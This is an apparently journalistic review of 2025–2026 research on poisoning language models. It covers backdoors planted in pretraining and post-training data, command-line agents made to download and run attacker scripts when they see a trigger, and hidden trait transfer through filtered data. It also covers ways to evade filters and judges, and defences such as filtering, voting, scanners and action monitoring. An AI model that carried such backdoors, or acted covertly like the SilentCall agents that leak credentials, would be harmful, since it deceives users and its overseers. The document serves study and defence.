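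The team also tried a stand-in for safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent, and for Pythia, 2,000 cut it almost to zero. This test favoured the defence, because the training directly opposed the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training would oppose a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, but it may not oppose one that makes a model write insecure code. Souly and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training, particularly in larger models.

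### How far the result reaches

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and does little harm. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for backdoors that insert flaws into code or get past safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The models were also small, and none was trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is more than 20 times as large as the largest one in the experiment. Banerjee and Aarne overstate the result when they cite the study as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size".

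The researchers also placed the poison directly in the training data, so the study does not measure an attacker's chance of getting it there. Documents that consist mostly of random tokens would probably fail the quality filters that many developers use. Anthropic argues that access to the dataset was always the attacker's main difficulty, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poison by making it longer.

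Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested 250 poisoned documents on a harder behaviour, making an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then gave them clean post-training. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. With 50,000, it succeeded on 0.6 to 20.8 per cent of prompts when the trigger was a rare string. These were single runs, and Souly and colleagues measured their main backdoor before any post-training, so the failures at 250 documents may reflect the harder behaviour, the clean post-training, or both. They are still good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor.

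Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data during fine-tuning can make poison stronger. They instructed a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. Such a copy can pick up habits from the model that wrote its training data, but this one never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered 72 per cent of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4 per cent of the time.

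Their explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training can attribute the German to either one. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the habit then doesn't show in ordinary conversation. Clean lists have the task without the name or the German habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, in which the share of the habit that the copy shows is

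L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3 per cent, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives 76 per cent. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), the figure stays at 3 per cent however many there are.

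Replacing the clean lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero, which is consistent with that last point. Most pretraining text is unrelated to any particular poisoned document, and Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining, so their result may not carry over. They also found that the attack still needs a minimum amount of poison, about 500 examples for Qwen3-8B. But trying to make suspect fine-tuning data safe by mixing in similar clean data can make it less safe.

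The poison rate still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compares pairs of models, one trained on clean text and the other on text with a share corrupted at random. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Under such a law, a fixed number of bad documents does less damage as the dataset grows, at a rate determined by a. The paper proves that under standard smoothness assumptions a would generally be 2, so halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so the law can't yet predict the damage to a much larger model. It does suggest that campaigns such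 as Poison Fountain, which aim at general damage, can't rely on 250 documents.

### False medical facts without a trigger

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) instead planted medical misinformation that needs no trigger. Anyone who asks about the subject may receive the false answer, so the attacker doesn't have to get a special phrase into the prompt. For the same reason, a tester can find the problem by asking the right medical question.

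According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study by Alber and colleagues, misinformation made up 0.001 per cent of the training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. That share of poisoned data is about six times the share that 250 documents made up when they backdoored the 13-billion-parameter model, and less than a third of the share for the 600-million-parameter model. The strength of the two attacks can't be compared, because Souly and colleagues made a behaviour appear almost on command, whereas Alber and colleagues made an existing kind of error somewhat more common.

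Dilution may also matter more for false facts, because clean text can contradict them. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports in its supplement how often medical terms occur in The Pile, a public training corpus. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent, and the names of particular medicines were among the rarest. Fewer true statements would therefore contradict a false claim about a rarely mentioned drug. If dilution works this way, an attacker would need enough documents to outweigh what the corpus contains about that subject, and the size of the whole corpus would matter less.

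Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. According to the review, the defence caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers (its recall), and 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). The review gives the F1 score, which combines the two, as 85.7 per cent, but that score implies a precision of about 80.3 per cent. On either figure, roughly one warning in five was false, and about one harmful answer in 12 got through. The defence could be useful in a hospital where a doctor reads the warnings, but it depends on a reliable database of the subject and would not help against a backdoor that makes the model output code or switch language.

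### The arithmetic of filtering

Filtering the training data could remove poisoned documents before a model learns from them. If a filter catches a share r of poisoned documents, an attacker must submit K/(1 − r) of them to expect K to get through. For K = 250, that is 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90 per cent, 25,000 if it catches 99 per cent, and 250,000 if it catches 99.9 per cent.

These are averages, so an attacker who submits that many documents has about an even chance of getting 250 through. If the filter catches each document independently, submitting 10% more raises the chance to over 90%. In practice, a filter that recognises one document will probably recognise its near copies too, which favours the defender. But an attacker who can test documents against the filter in advance can submit only those that pass, and then the filter no longer increases the number they need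 to submit.

Even filters built for other purposes make the attacker's work harder. In the comment experiment by Graf and colleagues, the combined filters removed about 94.5 per cent of the test text that reached them. At that rate, an attacker would need to get about 4,600 poisoned comments to the filters for 250 to survive.

The same formula shows that r must be greater than 1 − K/N to keep the expected number of survivors below K. If an attacker can submit a million documents, the filter must catch more than 99.975 per cent of them to keep that number below 250, and more than 99.99 per cent to keep it below 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiment. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. A developer will also struggle to measure r, because it can test the filter only on kinds of poison it already knows about.

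A stricter filter usually also removes more clean text. If it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of Olmo 3's corpus, the developer loses 59 billion tokens in order to remove at most 420,000 tokens of poison, or about 140,000 clean tokens for each poisoned one. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the developer still loses 5.9 billion tokens. A filter for strange text is also likely to reject a disproportionate amount of unusual but valuable material, such as computer code, tables and writing in less common languages.

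Having people check the rejected documents does not solve this, because so few of them would be poisoned. Suppose one document in 100,000 is poisoned, and a filter catches 92 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. In every 100,000 documents, it would flag about 1,000 clean ones and, on average, slightly less than one poisoned one. Alber and colleagues measured a precision of about 80 per cent, but precision depends on how common the harmful material is, so it would be much lower in a corpus like this.

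Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to act first. The developer can then inspect the data and the trained model with methods the attacker may not have foreseen. Developers have this advantage only if they keep their training data and re-examine it.

### A guarantee from voting

Another defence provably works however well the attacker disguises the poison. The developer assigns each training document to a group using a fixed rule that depends only on the document's content, such as a cryptographic hash. The developer then trains a separate model on each group, puts every question to all the models, and returns the most common answer.

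A document that an attacker adds falls into one group, so it can influence only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two votes. If 250 added documents fall into 250 groups, they can cut the lead by 500. An answer that leads by more than 500 votes therefore stays the same, whatever the documents contain.

Suppose 1,000 models vote 800 to 200. If the attacker flips 250 of the majority's votes, the result is 550 to 450, and the original answer still wins. If the vote had been 700 to 300, the same attack would make it 450 to 550 and reverse the result. Editing an existing document can do twice the damage of adding one, because the edit changes the document's hash and may move it to another group. That would affect two models and could reduce the lead by four votes.

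This guarantee depends on the number of poisoned documents, which is also what mattered in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, but it is impractical for pretraining. A lead of more than 500 requires at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Splitting Olmo 3's corpus among 501 models would give each about 11.8 billion tokens, roughly what the smallest model in the 250-document experiment received at the standard ratio. The developer would have hundreds of weak models instead of one capable one, and would have to run all of them for every answer.

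The problem is worse for models that generate text. They would have to vote on each token, and their votes would often split between several reasonable next words, so a lead of 500 could require thousands of models. They also couldn't start from a common pretrained model or share post-training data, since poison in anything they share could change every vote. Voting is more practical for small classifiers that give one of a few answers, including some of the filters that decide which documents enter a corpus. Training several hundred of those can be affordable.

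## Backdoored command-line agents: a 2026 experiment

An agent with a backdoor can damage the computer it works on, which is more serious than a chatbot producing gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider who can only publish web text could plant such a backdoor, even if the developer's later training is clean. Their side experiment with 250 poisoned documents failed, but the main experiment used about 2,000 times as much poison, and the backdoor survived every later stage of training.

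### Poisoned web text and clean post-training

The attacker in this experiment doesn't know the model's design, the rest of the training data, or the format in which the finished agent will receive requests. The attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text, up to 0.1 per cent of it, and can't control where they appear. The target is an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer's command line. The attacker wants the agent to respond to the trigger with a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. Because the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, a model that has memorised one fixed command can be used to cause different kinds of harm.

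The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of public models. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. Post-training followed the same order as Olmo 3's. It began with about 144,000 example answers, nearly half of them for command-line tasks, continued with 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers about safety, and ended with 200 automatically graded command-line tasks.

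Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned documents. The first imitated conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. The second stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer. A language model wrote both kinds on thousands of topics, so that the documents had little in common besides that link.

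The experiment also compared two triggers. One was a row of punctuation marks that ordinary text never contains, so the attacker must later put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path (a file's address on a computer) that includes the company name "anthropic". Some computers would already have such paths, so the attacker would have nothing left to do after the poisoning. A defender also can't strip ordinary paths out of requests without breaking the agent's normal work.

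### Success after each stage of training

The researchers tested each backdoor on about 1,000 prompts and had the model answer each one 32 times. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contained the malicious command. Pass@32 is the share of prompts with the command in at least one of their 32 answers. The table shows the results for prose poison at 0.1 per cent, averaged over three training runs.

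| Trigger | Weights | Pass@32 after pretraining | After example answers | After preference pairs | After graded tasks (range of runs) | Final Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% |
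| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Clean post-training activated the backdoor instead of removing it. After pretraining, a model can continue text but hasn't learned to answer requests, so it seldom produced a command from what it had read. Once the example answers had taught it the format, the planted link took effect, and the next two stages hardly changed it. Souly and colleagues had found that 100,000 clean examples nearly erased a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. Here the poison was present throughout pretraining, and the clean examples probably never showed the right response to a request with one of these paths.

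Imitated conversations worked far less well. In the largest model, they reached a final Pass@32 of 3.2 per cent with file paths and 0.0 per cent with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites the pattern of response learned from imitated conversations, but not the supposed fact learned from prose. The prose models also probably learned from more separate examples, which may have contributed to the difference, because the recipe allows for 500,000 prose documents but only 200,000 conversations within the same number of tokens.

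The backdoor almost never activated without its trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never issued it. The file-path backdoor also worked on paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents. But the paper reports no test in which those models received the same requests with another company's path, so it is unclear how much the backdoor depends on the company name.

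The requests also differed between the two triggers. Those with file paths asked the agent to set up machines, and at least one mentioned a remote setup script, which makes a download command a natural answer. The researchers had excluded download and installation tasks from the requests with the rare string. Some of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

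Capability scores did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on five standard benchmarks, against 58.3 for the clean model. After post-training, they chose the right first word of a command 67.2 per cent of the time, against 64.6 for the clean model, and matched the whole reference command 11.5 per cent of the time, against 11.9.

### One attempt or 32

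Pass@1 measures the risk in a single request, which for the largest model was about one in two with a file path and one in 55 with the rare string. Pass@32 measures the risk when an agent handles the same request many times, as in a nightly job.

Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger over many turns and users, but it understates the risk when those users send different requests. If each of 32 unrelated requests has a 1.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.018)³², or about 44 per cent. The measured Pass@32 was lower, at 10.5 per cent, because the rare string worked on only about a tenth of the prompts, and on those it worked in roughly one attempt in six.

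Both figures measure how often the malicious command appeared in the models' answers; the researchers did not run it. A second language model checked a sample and judged that 98.5 per cent of the file-path commands and 93.7 per cent of the rare-string ones would have worked. Requiring approval before an agent runs a command, or denying the agent internet access, would stop many of these commands.

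### From poison rates to tokens and documents

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model once at each of two lower doses of prose poison, using the rare string. The final Pass@32 was 0.8 per cent at a dose of 0.01 per cent (10 million tokens) and 1.4 per cent at 0.0005 per cent (500,000 tokens). They attribute the higher result at the lower dose to chance.

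The abstract emphasises that the attack still works at 0.0005 per cent, a claim based on about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts by one model. That model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. But it is very weak, and the two smaller models scored zero after the full training with the same number of documents and the file-path trigger.

Those 500,000 tokens are close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues counted in their 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' total was spread over 2,500 documents because each was much shorter, at about 200 tokens. Their failed runs with 250 documents therefore contained only about 50,000 tokens of poison. The agent backdoor looks much harder to plant than the gibberish one by document count, but the difference is smaller by token count.

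The two studies don't yet give a single scaling law. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text and found that it hardly mattered. Hu and colleagues trained every model in their main experiment on the same amounts of clean text and poison, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. They also trained the smallest model on 167 tokens per weight and the largest on only 25, so it is hard to attribute the rise in success to model size alone.

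A few of the side experiments were closer in design to the 250-document study. In these, the training data for each of the three model sizes contained 50,000 poisoned documents and roughly 25 tokens of text per weight. With the rare string, the final Pass@32 was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. These results fit neither a constant-number rule, under which the figures would be similar, nor the claim that larger models are more vulnerable, under which they would rise steadily with size. However, each figure comes from a single run, and even at the highest dose the three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent.

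The studies also measured success at different stages of training. Finding a common law would require planting both behaviours in the same models and testing them at the same stage. It would also require separately varying the number of documents, their length and the amount of clean text, and repeating every run.

The difficulty of the attack also depends on whether it requires a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of poisoned documents. In Olmo 3's corpus, 0.1 per cent would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 30 million of these short documents. If a fixed number is enough, 500,000 might do. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try some 380 million pages to get that many through. An organisation with its own websites would find it easier, but even the Pravda network's 40,000 archived English-language pages are far fewer than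 500,000.

Hu and colleagues tested no defences. They added the poison to FineWeb after its filters had run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it those filters would have caught. They argue that poison written as prose is hard to filter because it contains no conversation format to search for and, when it uses file paths, no strange string either. They also skipped the training on selected high-quality data that many developers, including the Olmo team, do between pretraining and post-training. They expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small ones. They planted only one fixed command, so it is still an open question whether pretraining poison could teach a coding agent to write flaws that suit each program it edits.

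### Scanning a finished model for its trigger

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations, many of which are fragments of training examples. It then picks out recurring strings and tests pieces of them as triggers.

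Three signs distinguish a real trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. The scanner combines measures of all three into one score and keeps the ten best candidates. It then adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions and reports a backdoor if the answers become nearly identical. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

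The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that write insecure code when they see a particular year. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same sentence, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Thirteen clean models is also a small sample for measuring false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still pass all 13 about 5 per cent of the time. False alarms would at least be easy to check, since the scanner returns a candidate trigger that a person can try out.

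Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed the new scanner, compared it with two methods from 2025. Of the 36 models that both ICLScan and the new scanner examined, ICLScan identified 13 as backdoored and the new scanner identified 31, although ICLScan had been given the backdoor's behaviour. The other method, BAIT, scored between 43 and 92 per cent on three groups of models, below the new scanner each time, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

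According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that customers reach only through an online service. The backdoor in the agent experiment does produce a fixed command. But Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, and a model may not leak pretraining documents as readily when the scanner prompts it with a chat marker. Simple questions also might not set off a backdoor that works on requests to set up a machine.

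Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find a backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that it is impossible, because every model has countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. An instruction to answer in Spanish, for example, also changes all the output that follows. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no such knowledge, but its last step used one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so whoever runs it has to choose which kinds of harm to look for.

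Knowing the attacker's goal may not be enough to find a backdoor's trigger. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned a few hundred backdoored models and used that knowledge to search for the triggers. Two methods that gradually adjust a prompt until the model misbehaves found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method, which measures how strongly each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusing, found the trigger 42 per cent of the time. Trying thousands of tokens often worked too, but many tokens other than the trigger also set off the behaviour, because the crude fine-tuning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

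Their models' benchmark scores also showed signs of tampering. Scores on three common benchmarks barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points. Hu and colleagues used the same three benchmarks but not TruthfulQA, so the unchanged scores they found don't rule out other side effects.

### Tests from outside and inside the model

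A tester without access to the weights can only send prompts and read the answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two ways to do this on six models: repeating the same prompt, and feeding each answer back as the next prompt. Feeding answers back exposed a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds, against 0.83 per cent for repetition. On clean models, it raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,185 rounds, and repetition raised none in 1,200. Running more rounds may not be enough to expose a trigger, since neither method found anything in one of the six models. It also increases the chance of a false alarm. At the measured rate, 200 rounds on a clean model would produce at least one about 29 per cent of the time.

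A tester with access to the weights can compare a fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test of this kind that at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which had simply learned at a different rate. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. However, the threshold for one of the three model families is based on a single clean model. The test also needs a trustworthy earlier version, which doesn't exist if the model was poisoned during pretraining.

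Other methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to match the suspect model's activations, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger stood out clearly from harmless ones. Prompts that resembled the trigger also stood out, though less strongly. For example, when the trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, the method also picked up calm talk about Harry Potter and obsessive talk about other stories. A tester could therefore get a warning without guessing the exact trigger, but would still need to try prompts on a related subject.

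Some detectors check each input while the model is running. Researchers usually rate them by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports between 0.987 and 0.992 for its method on a model with 8 billion weights and a simple trigger. With a more complex trigger in another model, two older detectors that rely on activations fell almost to chance, while the new method stayed near perfect. The number of false alarms a user would see also depends on the operator's threshold and how rare triggered inputs are, so it can't be worked out from AUROC alone.

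Researchers may find the trace of a trigger inside a model without being able to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the internal features of models that switch from English to French or German after a known trigger. The researchers could separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of the features that detected the trigger had no control over the switch. Suppressing other features stopped it.

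### Checking what the agent does

The agent has to issue a command before it can do harm, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run. Even without knowing the trigger, a developer could confine the agent to a restricted environment, allow only listed commands, or require a person to approve risky ones.

*SilentCall* (2026) offers some support from a different attack. It fine-tuned agents to behave normally until the computer's date showed 2026, and then to send out credentials in a hidden request alongside the proper one. The user saw the same answer in both cases. According to a summary in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the hidden request appeared in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered cases and standard alignment benchmarks missed it, but monitoring the agent's requests caught it. Such monitoring depends on the harmful action looking different from legitimate work, so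 an agent that writes a security flaw into a program it was asked to edit would be much harder to catch.

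## Poisoned post-training data that inspection misses

Hu and colleagues gave their agents clean post-training, but a developer can't assume that its own post-training data is clean. This data determines how the finished model answers and what it refuses, which makes it an attractive target. The dataset is small enough for a developer to check every example, but in one experiment a judge model given an exact description of the attack still missed more than 94 per cent of the poisoned examples.

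### Who writes post-training data

Much of this data comes from people paid to write it. A developer may hire contractors to write answers or pick the better of two, or it may buy datasets from a supplier that hires the writers. A contractor can corrupt only the examples assigned to them, whereas an employee of the supplier may be able to corrupt everything it delivers. Developers also download public instruction sets, which the maintainer or anyone who takes over the maintainer's account can change. Anyone with a user account can submit ratings. Developers also use other models to write examples because this is cheaper than hiring people, and whoever writes those models' instructions can influence every example.

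*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) classifies attackers by their access. Some can edit a model's weights, some publish small add-ons that other people merge into their models, and some can only upload data to a commercial fine-tuning service. Most published attacks require only that the attacker can add bad examples to the training data.

An outsider will usually find a private dataset harder to reach than the public web, but poisoning it can be worth the effort. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, clean post-training removed most of what small models had learned from poisoned comments. Poison in the post-training data is followed by less clean training. The attacker can also supply a large share of a small dataset. Two thousand examples are 40 per cent of a set of 5,000, while 40 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would be about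 2.4 trillion tokens. If the data is private, outside researchers also can't inspect it and report the poison.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

People who inspect data generally expect harmful examples to look harmful, so they can miss harmless-looking data that changes a model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues found such data while studying distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). In their experiment, published in *Nature* and described in MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), they instructed a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that referred to animals. A student trained on the lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent without this training.

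Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Student models trained on numbers from a badly behaved teacher gave answers that encouraged violence or crime, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation that, under suitable conditions, a student that imitates the teacher's output moves in the teacher's direction if both started with the same weights.

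A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of this change with d is the same multiple of |Jd|², which can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about, and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even with shared starting weights, the calculation doesn't show that the student will move far enough to display the trait.

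Tang and colleagues tested how much a shared base model matters, using small public models whose makers had varied one ingredient of pretraining at a time. They counted a trait as transferred if the student was more likely to name the target animal than any student in a control group. With identical Pythia models, this happened in 97 per cent of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, it happened in 19 per cent, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between two different architectures, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points. Traits can therefore transfer without a shared base model, but the effect is usually weak.

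Other results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method worked in only one of four models and failed for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before each prompt. One student model mentioned the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without any. Tang and colleagues did get a trait to transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million weights, so it remains unclear whether full fine-tuning prevents the effect in larger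 models.

Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. The preference transferred this way too, and more consistently than through lists of numbers. A text filter would have nothing to find, because the teacher wrote none of the text. When the team excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation, the transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear.

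### Phantom Transfer

A developer who buys question-and-answer data is unlikely to train on lists of numbers, and could avoid most subliminal learning by using a teacher from another model family. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that overcomes both obstacles. The researchers used Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers. A teacher model with a hidden liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote new, short answers to the instructions. The researchers then deleted every answer that a keyword list or a judge model flagged for any trace of the subject. The remaining data looked like an ordinary dataset for teaching a model to be brief. For example, when asked what an API is, the teacher answered "A software intermediary."

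The team fine-tuned four student models on this data and asked each one roughly 50 questions about its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country. Models trained on clean short answers almost never named the target. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on answers written by Google's Gemma 3 with a random tenth of them removed, named Reagan 80 per cent of the time, Catholicism 64 per cent, the United Kingdom 50 per cent and Stalin 33 per cent.

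Cloud and colleagues found that their effect fell almost to zero when a Qwen model learned from GPT-4o's lists. In this experiment, a Qwen model trained on Gemma 3's answers chose Reagan 96 per cent of the time, while Gemma 4, a newer model from the teacher's family, chose him only 6 per cent of the time. Whether two models belong to the same family is therefore a poor guide to the strength of this attack. The strength also varied a lot by subject, as the same Qwen model chose Catholicism only 12 per cent of the time.

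The researchers tried 11 measures on the data, including a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. The table covers five of the measures and shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, named the target after each.

| Treatment of the data before training | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth removed (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter tuned to the attack | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
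| Judge model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Every answer rewritten by another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on poisoned examples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so differences of ten points can easily arise by chance. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the judge and the rewriting as marginal, which understates the effect of the rewriting. It cut the success rate by at least half for three of the four subjects in GPT-4.1 Mini, though it did less in the full GPT-4.1, where the rate for Reagan fell only from 80 to 60 per cent. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the researchers trained it on the attacker's own data, which no real defender would have had.

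The judge was told the target, the method and which model had written the answers, and was given examples of what to look for. It flagged between 1.4 and 5.8 per cent of the poisoned answers, depending on the subject. A judge without this information flagged at most 1.2 per cent of them, but 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset.

These rates are low partly because of the study's design. The informed judge was GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the researchers had used to clean the poisoned data, so it had already rejected most of what it could recognise. A different judge might have caught more, but a real attacker can also run the available judges over the data before delivering it.

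More importantly, the remaining answers still changed the student. Each answer seems to carry very little of the signal. The classifier sorted answers into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, and was right only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all large models learn similar associations between subjects and phrasings, so thousands of slight wording choices add up. This would explain why the trait crosses between model families and partly survives rewriting, but they have not identified the wording responsible.

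The share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, unlike in the 250-document experiment. Two thousand poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The main datasets contained only poisoned answers, so the headline results apply to a developer who gets a whole instruction set from one bad source. An attacker who adds a few hundred poisoned examples to a large dataset would probably achieve much less.

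The researchers also made a version with a trigger, in which student models favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor the rewriting stopped it, and questioning the finished model exposed it less reliably than it did the plain version.

Several things could limit the attack in practice. The team did not check whether human readers would notice something the judges missed. The method also depends on a setting where short answers are welcome. The team trained the open models with LoRA, so the objection by Nief and colleagues may apply here too. Many developers train all the weights during post-training, and the GPT-4.1 results can't show whether the attack works in that case because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

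### Inductive backdoors

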